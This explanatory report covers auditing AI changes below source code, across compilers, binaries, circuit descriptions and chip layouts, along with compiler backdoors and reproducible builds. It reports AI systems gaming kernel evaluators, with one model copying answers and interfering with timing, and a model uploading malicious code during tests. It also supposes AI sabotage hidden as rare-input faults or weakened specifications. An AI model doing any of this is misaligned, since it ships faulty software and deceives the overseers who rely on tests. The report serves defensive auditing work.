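# Auditing AI changes to compilers, hardware descriptions and chip layouts

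## The layers between source code and silicon

Computer programs and chips both reach their final form through a series of translations. A programmer writes source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into the instructions that a processor runs. A circuit designer writes a description of a circuit, and a chain of design tools turns it into the pattern of shapes from which a factory makes a chip. People write and review the first form in each series, called the source level, but they rarely look at the later forms, which software produces for other software to use.

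AI systems now work on those later forms too, rewriting compiler output, editing circuit descriptions and arranging the parts of a chip. Auditing such a change means checking whether what will run still does what its designers intended, and nothing else. The difficulty is easiest to see by following one small example down each chain.

### From source code to binary

Packt's *Getting familiar with LLVM IR*, a programming tutorial, uses a C function with a single line in its body. The program stores a number, `globvar`, whose value is 12. The function `add` takes an integer `a` and returns `globvar + a`. Suppose the programmer has also left a comment: 12 is the delivery charge, and nobody should change it without asking the accounts department. (The comment is an addition to the tutorial's example, but real source code is full of such remarks.)

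The compiler first translates this text into an intermediate representation (IR), its own internal language. According to mcyoung.xyz (2023), a compiler engineer's site, the IR of LLVM, a widely used family of compiler components, resembles an assembly language for an imaginary machine with unlimited registers, which are slots that each hold one value. This step removes the comment but keeps the names `add`, `globvar` and `a`. The one line becomes six instructions: reserve a place in memory for `a`, store `a` there, load `globvar`, load `a` again, add the two, and return the result.

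The compiler also adds a flag that the programmer never typed, and this flag can change what the finished program does. C doesn't define what happens when a sum of signed integers is too large for its type, so the compiler marks the addition `nsw`, for "no signed wrap", and later steps may assume that such an overflow never happens.

An optimiser then improves the IR. In this example, it removes the unnecessary trip through memory. In larger programs, it also copies functions into the places that call them, unrolls loops, and reorders or deletes operations. The last part of the compiler produces assembly, a human-readable form of one processor family's instructions. To do this, it chooses which instructions carry out each operation, which registers and memory locations hold the data, and how to build loops and conditions out of jumps (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2018). On the x86-64 processors common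 in PCs, `add` typically becomes three instructions: copy the argument, add the number stored at a certain address, and return. These take up nine bytes in the binary, the file of machine instructions that the processor runs.

Vendors ship that binary, and *Behavioral Containment* (2026), a paper on finding known flaws in compiled programs, notes that they commonly strip out the table of internal function names first. Reading the binary then requires a decompiler, a tool that works backwards from machine code to something like C. Without the names, the decompiler invents labels such as `FUN_0013a1f0` and `param_1`. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026), which covers 405 studies going back to 1973, describes the decompiler's output as a reconstruction from whatever information remains. It is generally not the original source, because many different source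 texts compile to the same binary.

The reader can fully recover the arithmetic of `add`, which adds a stored number to its argument. The binary no longer contains any reference to the delivery charge or the accounts department. If someone had changed the 12 to a 13, the reader could not tell from the binary that 13 was wrong.

### From circuit description to chip

Designers write digital circuits in a hardware description language (HDL) such as Verilog. The documentation of Yosys, an open-source design tool, gives the example `y <= a + b`, triggered by a clock. A simulator runs this line once per clock tick, like a statement in a program. In hardware, the line becomes an adder that continuously computes `a + b` and a register that stores the sum at each tick. A description of a circuit as registers and the logic between them is called a register-transfer level (RTL) description.

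A synthesis tool turns RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. The tool has to replace the plus sign with gates that add. Adding one column of binary digits takes two input bits and a carry from the previous column, and gives a sum bit and a new carry. Nine NAND gates can do this (a NAND gate outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1). Four such blocks in a row add two four-bit numbers, so the one plus sign becomes 36 gates.

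Real tools choose from a wider range of parts, a library of ready-made cells for one factory's process. In Cornell's *ECE 6745 Lab 6*, students run a four-bit adder of this kind through commercial software. They set a limit of one nanosecond on the delay from any input to any output, and the tool searches for a circuit that meets it while keeping area and power low. They then repeat the run with a more aggressive optimisation command and look up which cells the tool picked this time.

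The loss of structure is more drastic in a bigger design. *Synthesis with Yosys* (Gürkaynak and Benini, 2026) leads students through the synthesis of a small complete system on a chip. The number of cells jumps when arithmetic operators are turned into generic gates. A later step, flattening, removes most of the modules, the named blocks into which the designers had divided their work. Engineers choose to flatten a design, even though this makes it harder to debug, because Yosys does not optimise across module boundaries.

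Physical design turns the netlist, which has no geometry yet, into a layout, the set of geometric shapes on each layer from which the factory manufactures the chip. *OpenLayout* (2026), a paper on a platform for physical design, describes five steps: dividing the chip area into regions, laying out the power grid, placing the cells, building the network that distributes the clock, and routing the wires.

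Cornell's *ECE 6745 Lab 7* takes the same adder through to this file. In the process, the tool inserts tap cells, which make electrical contact with the silicon underneath, and filler cells, which close gaps in the rows. Neither appears in the RTL, so someone who finds an unfamiliar rectangle in the layout cannot tell from the RTL whether it belongs there.

Two standard checks follow. The first compares the shapes with the factory's rules on widths and spacings. The second extracts the connections from the shapes and compares them with the netlist. Neither tests whether the circuit is supposed to add. The handout warns that the small adder may fail the second check because of missing power connections, so students learn early about a kind of mismatch that people accept without investigating.

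### Who reads each layer

Programmers read source code. Compiler engineers read IR, and most material for learning it is written for them, according to mcyoung.xyz, though other programmers who care about speed would also benefit from it. Security analysts read binaries, mostly when they have no source. On the hardware side, RTL has the most readers. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 industry study in which verification teams averaged over 14 engineers at their peak, alongside about 12 designers who spent half their time on verification. Hardly anyone reads a netlist or a layout from end to end. Engineers open a piece in a viewer when a tool's report points to it, and Gürkaynak and Benini advise drawing schematics only for small selections.

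Volume is part of what makes the lower layers hard to audit. Zheng and colleagues report that modern chips contain tens to hundreds of billions of transistors. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes executables that often had hundreds or thousands of functions, with perhaps a dozen lines of relevant code among them. Each function is also slow to review because compiled code is harder to read than its source.

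Trust in deterministic tools is the real justification for reviewing only the source. A compiler applies the same rules to every program, and the same input with the same settings should give the same output. If the rules are right, reviewing the source also covers the binary. Many people use the compiler, so a fault in its rules tends to surface, and one correction then fixes it for everyone.

That trust can be misplaced. The most famous example is a trusting-trust attack, where a compiler binary adds hidden behaviour although its own source is clean. Hardware engineers trust their tools less. Good chip designers "never trust their tools", according to the Cornell handout, which has students rerun the whole test suite on the netlist after synthesis. Commercial flows add a formal comparison of RTL with netlist. Most software teams have no routine step for comparing the binary with the source.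 Much of the difference is financial, because a defect that reaches the factory can force another manufacturing run, whereas a software company can usually send out a patch.

### What changes when an AI system edits a lower layer

In an ordinary change, someone edits the source, a colleague reads the altered lines, and the tools regenerate the lower layers. When an AI system edits the IR, the binary or the netlist directly, the source stays the same and so describes only the earlier version. The change exists only as a difference between two low-level files, with no comment and few meaningful names. The AI system can supply an explanation, but that is another output of the same system, and nothing ties it to the edited bytes the way a compiler ties source to binary.

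The argument from deterministic tools also fails. A compiler optimisation is a rule that somebody wrote and others could read, and it has since run on many programs. Each edit by a language model is a one-off, and success on one netlist is only weak evidence that the model will succeed on the next.

Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe the hazard in a related task, using language models to recover source code from binaries. The models can produce syntactically correct code that behaves slightly differently from the original. If a model made the same mistake while editing a binary, the error would ship with the program instead of only misleading someone reading the recovered code.

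A direct edit is also lost at the next rebuild from source unless the team keeps the edited file as its master copy, in which case the source no longer determines the product. These problems are less serious when an AI system only chooses settings for a conventional tool, such as the order of a compiler's optimisation steps. The tool's own rules still produce the output, so most of the usual reasons for trusting it still apply.

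### Four causes, five kinds of audit

If an AI system edits an adder's netlist and the new circuit gives a wrong sum for some inputs, the error could have arisen in four ways.

The same faulty netlist, gate for gate, could have any of four causes. The AI system may have made an honest error, such as misconnecting a carry wire. It may have optimised for the test instead of the task. If training or instructions reward a small circuit that passes a test suite, removing gates that no test exercises improves the score. An outsider may have manipulated the system or its tools, for instance by tampering with a file it read. Or the system may have sabotaged the circuit to pursue an aim its operators do not share. A deliberate hidden change to a circuit is called a hardware trojan, whoever makes it.

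Published methods of checking fall into five kinds:

- Test: run the program, or simulate the circuit, on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.
- Rebuild and compare: produce the object again from its source, preferably with independent tools, and look for differences.
- Prove: establish by logic, for all permitted inputs, that the new version does only what the old one allowed, or that it never does some forbidden thing.
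- Read: have a person or an AI system study the low-level form and judge what it does.
- Inspect the object: examine the article as delivered, for instance by imaging the layers of a finished chip and comparing them with the layout.

A proof of equivalence that covers every input exposes the wrong sum whether the AI system introduced it by mistake or on purpose. Exhaustive testing does too, and the Cornell adder is small enough to test this way, because two four-bit numbers make only 256 pairs. Two 64-bit numbers make 2¹²⁸ pairs, which would take about 10²² years to test at a billion pairs a second.

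Testers of real designs therefore sample, and their chance of catching a fault depends heavily on its cause. If a circuit is wrong on a fraction p of its inputs, n independent random tests catch the fault with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a million, ten million tests are almost certain to find it. An honest error may well be that common, though some appear only on rare inputs. If an AI system has fitted a circuit to a fixed test suite, the circuit will pass that suite however often testers run it. A saboteur can choose a fault that appears on only one of the 2¹²⁸ input pairs, which random testing has almost no chance of finding.

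How well a reviewer can find a flaw by reading the change also depends on what caused the flaw. A deliberate flaw may be disguised as routine code, unlike an honest mistake. If the reviewer is also an AI system, whatever manipulated the AI that made the change may manipulate the reviewer too. A second copy of a sabotaging model is also a poor choice of reviewer.

Rebuilding with a second set of tools exposes a difference, whether accidental or deliberate, unless both sets share the fault. Independent tools seldom share an accidental error, but an outsider who tampers with a component used by both can make them produce the same bad output. Rebuilding also helps little with edits that have no corresponding source, because the comparison flags all of them, good or bad. Imaging a chip can reveal both accidental and deliberate faults, but only those introduced after the reference layout was final.

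Even a proof is an independent check only if the AI system has no part in writing the specification. Zheng and colleagues warn that assertions, tests, repairs and proofs produced with language models can pass the available checks without capturing what the designers intended. If the system that edits the adder also writes its specification, one misreading can introduce the same error into both, and a saboteur could deliberately weaken the specification.

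Once a check has found a fault, it matters whether the cause was an honest error or sabotage. Engineers can correct an honest error in the netlist and look for similar slips, but if the fault was sabotage, they have to suspect every other edit the same system has made, including the ones that passed.

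## What AI systems already change below the source

Most public examples of AI systems changing code below the source involve kernels, the short programs that do the heavy arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU) or similar chip. Large AI companies run the same few kernels continuously on thousands of chips, so even a small gain in speed is valuable, and speed is easy to measure. Companies have published much less about circuits, and they usually announce the gain without releasing the circuit.

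### Kernels and compiler output

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has the longest public record in this area. Engineers give it a working program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores candidate programs. Language models propose changes, the evaluator scores the results, and the best versions become starting points for more proposals. The method can improve anything that a program can score, but it also favours any change that raises the score, including changes the evaluator's writers never intended to reward.

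One of AlphaEvolve's early targets was FlashAttention, a standard fast kernel for attention, the operation in which a language model weighs the parts of a text against one another. Google's machine-learning compiler, XLA, translates such a kernel into a series of intermediate representations (IRs), and AlphaEvolve edited those IRs directly. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the edits made the kernel up to 32.5% faster and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs 15% faster. Human engineers don't usually edit code at this level, because compilers have already optimised it heavily. XLA's developers meant the IR for debugging, not editing.

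During the search, the evaluator compared each edited version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs, which random tests alone couldn't establish. Google DeepMind hasn't explained how the experts confirmed this.

A correct optimised kernel can give slightly different results from the original, because computers round and optimised kernels often add the same numbers in a different order. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer adds first, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but 1 if it subtracts first. Testers therefore allow a margin of difference, and they may miss an error small enough to fall within it.

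Other AlphaEvolve projects carry less risk. A kernel multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices and the chip. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the size, which made an important kernel 23% faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. A poor tile size would slow the kernel down but wouldn't change the arithmetic.

The same reasoning mostly holds for a project on finished binaries. Propeller rearranges a compiled program so that code that runs together sits together in memory. In *AI-PROPELLER*, Ananda, Gupta and Grossman (2026) used AlphaEvolve to rewrite the policy that decides the order, and let the policy move code across function boundaries. Programs that earlier tools had already optimised ran 0.23% to 1.6% faster. People can read the policy, though hardly anyone will read the rearranged binaries. A bad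 policy should only make programs slower, provided that the rest of Propeller correctly handles every order the policy might choose.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) deals with a more sensitive kind of kernel. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted throughout, but it takes a hundred to a hundred thousand times more computation and memory. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to try to speed it up on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips. This time AlphaEvolve edited source code, but the aim was still to change what happened below the source. The XLA compiler transforms such code in hundreds of steps that programmers can't easily inspect, and two mathematically equivalent programs can end up running at very different speeds.

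Within 24 hours, on 100 TPU chips, AlphaEvolve cut the time for a key operation in one encryption scheme from 10 milliseconds to 4. Two operations in another scheme became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. The largest single saving came from removing a step that converted certain numbers to 8-bit integers before multiplying them. AlphaEvolve could remove the conversion because the numbers always lie between 0 and 255, and their existing 16-bit format represents every whole number in that range exactly.

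The deletion is correct, but it makes the code harder to maintain. The old version relied on the same range, and its 8-bit conversion showed the reader that a limit existed. Without that line, a later developer could miss the limit and change the encryption settings so that larger numbers appear. The 16-bit format can't represent 257 and rounds it to 256, so the kernel would give slightly wrong answers with no error message.

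For the first scheme, the project's evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate program, decrypted the result and compared it with the expected answer. For the second, it used hidden test cases. It also rejected encryption settings below a standard level of security. A programmer then reviewed the best program before merging it. An automatic check that the old and new code are equivalent could in principle reduce the need for that review, but Gorantala and colleagues call this an unsolved research problem.

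The researchers also worry about side channels, which leak secrets through something other than the output, such as running time. Tests that compare outputs can't detect these leaks. They chose homomorphic encryption as a first case partly because the kernel handles only encrypted data.

### An IR designed for agents

Agents that write GPU kernels have become useful enough for researchers to design an IR around them. In *CAKE* (Ye, Huang et al., 2026), a project from NVIDIA and Carnegie Mellon University, agents write in this IR instead of CUDA, NVIDIA's usual GPU programming language. A compiler then generates the CUDA. The agent has to declare every region of memory and every point where one group of threads hands data to another. These declarations let the compiler catch many memory and timing errors before anything runs and tell the agent which part of the program is at fault.

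The agents also wrote faster code in the more checkable language. On a clustering task, the best kernels written in the IR reached a median of 1.144 times the speed of a tuned baseline, compared with 0.928 times for the best kernels written directly in CUDA. With three runs per approach on one task, this is weak evidence against the idea that more checkable code must be slower. On a newer form of attention, the agents' kernels averaged 2.05 times the speed of the official version.

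Before accepting a kernel, the researchers compare its outputs with a trusted reference's on inputs of different sizes and distributions, then run it inside the software that will use it. Two open language models produced bit-for-bit the same results with one of the new kernels in place as they had before.

Agents also maintain most of the compiler, including the rules that reject faulty kernels. When a crash recurs, they turn it into a new rule. Each change must pass tests on a large collection of kernels, and people decide whether to merge it. The same kind of agent therefore writes both the kernels and the rules for judging them, and only the external reference and the human reviewers make the check independent.

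The team has offered some of its work to FlashInfer, a public library of kernels. At least one contribution consists of the generated CUDA, so that the library's users don't need CAKE. They also don't get the IR that made the kernel easier to check.

A language model can replace a compiler component. Valenzuela Ramirez, Gutierrez-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Translation of Compiler Intermediate Representation*, trained a model to translate the IR of GCC, the other major open-source compiler family, into LLVM IR. Programmers had written such translators by hand but struggled to keep them working as both compilers changed. The new model was up to 44 percentage points more accurate than general-purpose open models. The researchers checked whether its translations were valid LLVM IR and gave the right outputs on test inputs.

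One suggested use is to let GCC projects benefit from Alive2, a tool for translation validation on LLVM IR. But an Alive2 proof would apply to the translated program, and the tests would be the only evidence that this program matches the original.

### A C compiler written by 16 agents

A faulty compiler can introduce errors into every program it compiles, while a faulty kernel affects only one computation. In February 2026, Anthropic published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, in which Carlini describes how 16 Claude agents wrote a compiler in Rust, almost entirely by themselves and without internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

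The resulting compiler can build Linux 6.9 for three families of processors, as well as large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and the video tool FFmpeg. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including a notoriously difficult suite from GCC.

Each agent ran in a loop and chose its next task without asking anyone, so Carlini relied on tests to supervise the work and put most of the effort into the test environment. The tests had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude would solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks on every change.

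Each agent could take a different failure from a suite of small tests, but compiling Linux is one enormous task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. A script compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting system worked, the bug wasn't in the files compiled with Claude's compiler. If it failed, the script recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow the search. Some pairs of files failed together even though each file worked on its own, so the agents had to look for those pairs too.

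This is a clever way to find compiler bugs that stop Linux from working, but it misses bugs that leave Linux running, because the script never compares the two compilers' machine code. Such a comparison would reveal little anyway, since two correct compilers normally produce different instructions. The method also needs a trusted compiler, which may not exist for a new language or processor.

Carlini reports that the compiler can't produce compact enough code for an early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, so it calls GCC for that stage. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into a finished binary, were still buggy, and the demonstration used GCC's instead. Its code runs slower with all optimisations on than GCC's does with all of them off. The compiler isn't a drop-in replacement for an established one. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but didn't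 fully succeed, and concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what the model could do.

Anyone can download and read the source, but at 300 lines an hour, one reviewer would need more than 330 hours, or about two months of full-time work, to check what the agents wrote in two weeks. Carlini, whose job used to be looking for security holes in companies' products, was both excited and uneasy about the result. It is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done, and the prospect of "programmers deploying software they've never personally verified" is a real concern.

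### Circuits on their way into silicon

Google DeepMind's first published circuit change was a small one. In 2025, AlphaEvolve rewrote part of the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit in a TPU to remove some unnecessary bits. In a four-bit adder, for example, the largest possible sum is 15 + 15 = 30, which fits in five bits, so a sixth bit would always be 0. Removing it saves area and power. Removing the fifth bit would too, but every sum above 15 would be wrong.

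Google DeepMind required the rewrite to pass "robust verification methods", which it didn't name, though equivalence checking would be the standard choice. TPU designers confirmed that the rewrite was correct, and Google put it into an upcoming TPU. The practical gain is doubtful, because the synthesis tools independently found the same saving later in the design process. This first case mainly showed that an AI system could make a valid change in a form that designers read every day.

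In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published in May, chief scientist Jeff Dean reported that the system had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it was built directly into the silicon of the next generation of TPUs. By then, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for optimising TPU designs.

Google DeepMind has not published the circuit, the size of the gain or how anyone verified the circuit. Google very probably checked it before manufacture, since a mistake would be expensive, but outsiders can't tell whether engineers proved it equivalent to an older circuit, tested it on samples or did both. The method matters more because the circuit was described as "counterintuitive". If experienced designers find a circuit surprising, reading it is a weak check, and confidence has to come mainly from tests or proofs.

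OpenAI has disclosed even less about its first chip, Jalapeño. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reported that the company was testing it by June 2026. OpenAI developed the chip with Broadcom in nine months. According to Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved*, the partners credit part of that speed to OpenAI's models, which helped with design and optimisation, but they haven't disclosed which tasks the models did. The models may have changed the RTL or the layout, or only written scripts for other tools.

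In November 2026, a startup announced that AI agents had designed an entire processor architecture, called Frostbite. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, puts its performance per watt at 4.59 times that of a simple conventional core, or 3.83 times on the 15 workloads without AI tuning. These figures come from tests before manufacture, so no finished chip exists yet to compare with the design.

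### Agents that run the design tools

Most chip companies will meet AI through their suppliers of electronic design automation (EDA), the software for designing chips. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate this market, and all three now sell or demonstrate agents that plan a task, run the design tools and respond to the results. They are a different case from AlphaEvolve's edits, because conventional tools still do much of the actual work. (AI placement of chip blocks, an older use, also leaves the logic of the circuit alone.)

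In July 2026, Synopsys (2026) introduced an agent that runs the whole verification of a chip. It works out goals from the specification and the design, then directs other agents that plan tests, run them and trace failures to their causes. The company reports up to 50 times faster "time-to-validated RTL", with 20% better coverage. It compares the agent with "traditional verification workflows", a baseline too loosely defined for anyone to repeat the comparison.

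Coverage measures how much of a design the tests have exercised, so a fully covered design can still be wrong. The adder's description is a single line, `y <= a + b`, so one test that adds 3 and 4 covers every line. That test would miss a fault that appears only when the circuit adds 15 and 15. Engineers also use stricter measures, such as whether the tests have tried every planned combination of values, but an agent that writes the plan also chooses which combinations to include.

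A day later, Synopsys (2026) announced an autonomous debugging workflow developed with Microsoft and used by the chipmaker AMD. Early results showed up to 40% shorter cycle times. In October, Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* that the company is also working with OpenAI on GPT-Synopsys, a specialised model that will operate EDA tools.

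Its rivals are also building agents. *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (Burke, 2026) describes Cadence's new AuraStack agent and a set of "self-verifying" agents from Siemens. Earlier that year, Siemens added agents to its verification software, Questa One, to help engineers write designs, plan and run tests, and reach sign-off, when a team accepts the RTL as ready (Siemens, 2026).

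Downing (2026) writes in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that the new agents "all answer to older tools". Synopsys uses the same point to sell its products. In a statement reproduced in Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents*, the company calls its simulation and analysis software "ground-truth engines". Its conventional tools include VCS, which simulates circuits, PrimeTime, which checks whether signals arrive on time, and IC Validator, which checks the layout. Siemens' agents work with the Questa tools, and Cadence's ChipStack agent runs on top of Cadence's established design software.

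A simulator applies the same rules to an agent's work as to a person's, but a tool can check only what somebody specifies. In the Cornell exercise, students gave the adder a limit of one nanosecond. If an agent entered two nanoseconds by mistake, the timing tool would accept a circuit half as fast as the designers wanted. Engineers can also set a timing tool to ignore particular paths through the circuit, and a wrong instruction can hide a real fault.

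According to All About Industries' *When AI No Longer Just Assists but Controls EDA Workflows*, general-purpose agents can't reliably configure EDA tools, and may lose track or draw wrong conclusions over a long series of steps. The suppliers offer specialised agents as the remedy. Whether or not these do better, a reviewer needs the settings, any warnings the agent dismissed, and some assurance that the agent didn't change the tests, as well as a list of passed checks.

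### When the system learns to beat the test

The best-documented failures come from GPU kernels. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that appeared to write kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code. Outside users soon found that some of the most impressive results were false. Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave one kernel with an apparent 150-fold speed-up to a language model, which found the problem in 11 seconds. Once corrected, the kernel was three times slower than the code it was meant to improve.

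Sakana AI then acknowledged that its system had found a weakness in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Nobody had told the system to cheat, but the search kept whichever kernels scored best, and a kernel can run very fast by skipping the computation it is supposed to do.

Later measurements found more cases like this. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write kernels for KernelBench, a public set of 250 tasks. In an early version, 82 of the 250 kernels exploited a gap in how the benchmark measured time, and the apparent overall speed-up was 18-fold. The researchers noticed, closed the gap and trained again.

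METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported similar behaviour in OpenAI's o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When asked to write a fast kernel, o3 took the correct answer from the scoring program and interfered with the timing. METR found some form of cheating in about 30% of o3's runs across the set of AI research tasks that included this one. The models apparently recognised that their users wouldn't want this, since they disavowed such strategies when asked.

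In these cases, the kernel and the code that evaluated it shared the same memory or the same clock. A safer evaluator runs each candidate in isolation, stores the expected answers where the candidate can't access them, and measures time from outside. Hidden test cases also help. These precautions close only known gaps, and a strong search may find new ones, so an implausibly good score is a reason to inspect the kernel before accepting the result.

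Kernels that rely on the evaluator to supply the answer usually fail as soon as someone uses them outside the evaluation. A kernel that is correct on every tested input size but fails on others is more worrying, because it might run for months before anyone notices.

### Has an AI system sabotaged a lower layer?

The UK AI Security Institute (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026) and Anthropic (in its own assessments of September and October 2026) report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and uploaded a malicious package to a public repository during cybersecurity tests in 2026. The model used the ordinary routes by which programmers share their work and did not make changes below the source.

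No AI system is publicly known to have deliberately sabotaged IR, a binary, a circuit description, a netlist or a layout. The closest cases are the cheating kernels, but AI systems wrote those to get a high score, and any harm to users was a side effect.

The absence of known cases is only mildly reassuring. Companies rarely publish the circuits that AI systems have changed, so outsiders can't look for sabotage in them. Most of the published kernel projects also relied heavily on sampled tests, which would miss a fault designed to occur rarely.

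## Compiler backdoors and the rebuilding of compilers

People found ways to hide behaviour below the level of source code long before AI systems could edit that code. The best-known method uses a compiler, and the best-known defence is to build the same program again by a different route and check whether the bytes match.

### How a compiler can carry what its source doesn't show

Many compilers are written in the language they compile, so building each new version requires an older compiler. The developers of the programming language Rust wrote their first compiler in another language, OCaml, but abandoned that compiler long ago. According to Rust's *What Bootstrapping does*, the only way to build a modern version of the compiler is to use a slightly older one.

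*Whence '\n'?*, a post on a programming blog, traces a harmless example of a compiler inheriting information from an older compiler's binary. Programmers write `\n` for a newline character, which computers store as the number 10. The Rust compiler has to replace `\n` with 10, but the line of its source that does this doesn't contain the number. In effect, the line replaces `\n` with `\n`. This works because the older compiler used to compile that source already has the 10 in its binary and copies it into the new one. The number has passed from binary to binary at least 81 times since Rust 1.0. It originally came from the OCaml compiler, whose source does contain the number.

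Suppose that an early Rust compiler had inserted 11 instead of 10 for a newline. Every later version would have inherited the 11, and anyone reading the current source would find nothing wrong. Somebody would soon notice the error, because newlines are so common. A deliberate change that affected only one program could go unnoticed for much longer.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes the trusting-trust attack. Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, had altered a C compiler so that it added a secret password to the login program. The compiler also copied the whole alteration into any new version of itself that it compiled. Once such a compiler binary exists, its maker can remove the alteration from the compiler's source. Reviewers will then find nothing in the source of either the login program or the compiler, and recompiling both doesn't help,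 because the altered binary does the recompiling. Thompson added that any program that handles other programs could have been used in the same way, and that such changes are harder to detect at lower levels.

Thompson first read of the possibility in an Air Force document, but couldn't remember which. It was *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (Karger and Schell, 1974), a study of the Multics operating system, which the US military was using. Karger and Schell pointed out that a hidden change to a binary normally disappears when someone recompiles the program, but a change to the compiler could survive recompiling the entire system. They thought this quite practical, at perhaps five times the cost of their simpler attacks, and a foreign agent could easily have afforded several hundred times as much.

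Karger and Schell planted a harmless change in the Multics binaries, though they didn't build a compiler backdoor. They recall in *Thirty Years Later* (2002) that the manufacturer unknowingly delivered the change to a computer in the Pentagon. Their original published report hinted at the change, but it took about another year for anyone to find it.

Thompson tried the compiler attack on another group at Bell Labs. According to *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a bug made the compiler grow by one byte each time the group recompiled it. The group noticed the growth and experimented until the self-copying part broke, but Thompson isn't sure they ever understood what they had found.

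### Which real attacks were of this kind?

Attackers have compromised build tools several times since. In the 2015 attack known as XcodeGhost, they persuaded app developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software, which then added malicious code to the developers' apps. The security company FireEye reported more than 4,000 affected apps, including WeChat. In 2020, investigators discovered that malware in the build system of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, had added a backdoor to one of the company's products during compilation. In 2024, a maintainer of XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, turned out to have hidden a backdoor in two releases. Part of the malicious code was in the packaged source files but not in the project's public repository, where reviewers would normally look.

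None of these was a true trusting-trust attack, because the alteration didn't pass from one compiler to the next. App developers don't compile Xcode itself, for example, so the counterfeit copy couldn't pass its alteration to later versions. Apart from Thompson's trial and later demonstrations, the clearest case on Wheeler's page is an anecdote. The programmer Mike Stute recalls spending days on a program that kept changing back because a former graduate student had altered the compiler. Recompiling the compiler from its source didn't remove the alteration, which also added a backdoor to the login program. This is one person's recollection, so it is weak evidence of how often such attacks happen, though a well-made one would leave little evidence.

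### Reproducible builds

The SolarWinds attack is the easiest of the three to catch by rebuilding. The malicious code was in the shipped binary but not in the source, so someone who compiled the same source on an uncompromised machine would have got different bytes. However, untampered builds often differ too. A compiler may write the current time or the name of the folder it ran in into its output, or list files in whatever order the disk returned them. Developers have to remove these sources of variation before a difference can be evidence of tampering. They also have to record the exact version of every tool. The result is a reproducible build, which gives identical bytes whenever anyone compiles the same source in the same specified environment.

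The Reproducible Builds project (2026) maintains tools for this work. One makes a file system behave unpredictably, for instance by varying the order in which it lists files, to expose hidden dependencies on such details. Another, diffoscope, unpacks two files that don't match and finds where they differ.

In May 2026, Debian, one of the main Linux distributions, began requiring packages to be reproducible. Its software now stops a package from moving towards the next release if the package is new and nobody can reproduce it, or if it was reproducible before and no longer is (*bits from the release team*, 2026). Gevers (2026), in *Re: bits from the release team*, added that maintainers could ask for exceptions.

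Most packages already met the rule when it was introduced. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported that the checking service was already reproducing over 98% of packages for every type of processor. The service rebuilds each package from a file that lists the tools and settings of the original build. *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture* (Sibaud, 2026) reported that, among packages that are the same for all processors, 23,371 matched the original build and 414 didn't.

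Reproducibility looks much worse outside the distributions. Cannon (2026) points out in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* that PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, has no defined way of doing reproducible builds. In a study summarised by Reproducible Builds, Dietrich, Sun and colleagues examined 12,180 popular PyPI releases with two automatic rebuilding tools. Only 15.4% of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the other's were identical to the published files. The researchers then wrote a program that ignores differences it can classify as harmless, which let them accept 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that had started from equivalent source. Anyone who accepts rebuilds this way also has to trust the program's rules about what is harmless.

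Builds can also stop being reproducible over time. F-Droid, a distributor of open-source Android apps, tests whether an app is reproducible when publishing it. Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had passed this test. They rebuilt 83%, and 94% of those were still identical, so about 78% of the total passed again. Most of the other rebuilds failed because a component the app needed was no longer available. An auditor who may want to rebuild a binary in five years has to archive the tools and components now.

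Once the team has stored a language model's edit with the source, a rebuild can confirm that the binary contains that edit and no other change, but it can't confirm that the edit was right.

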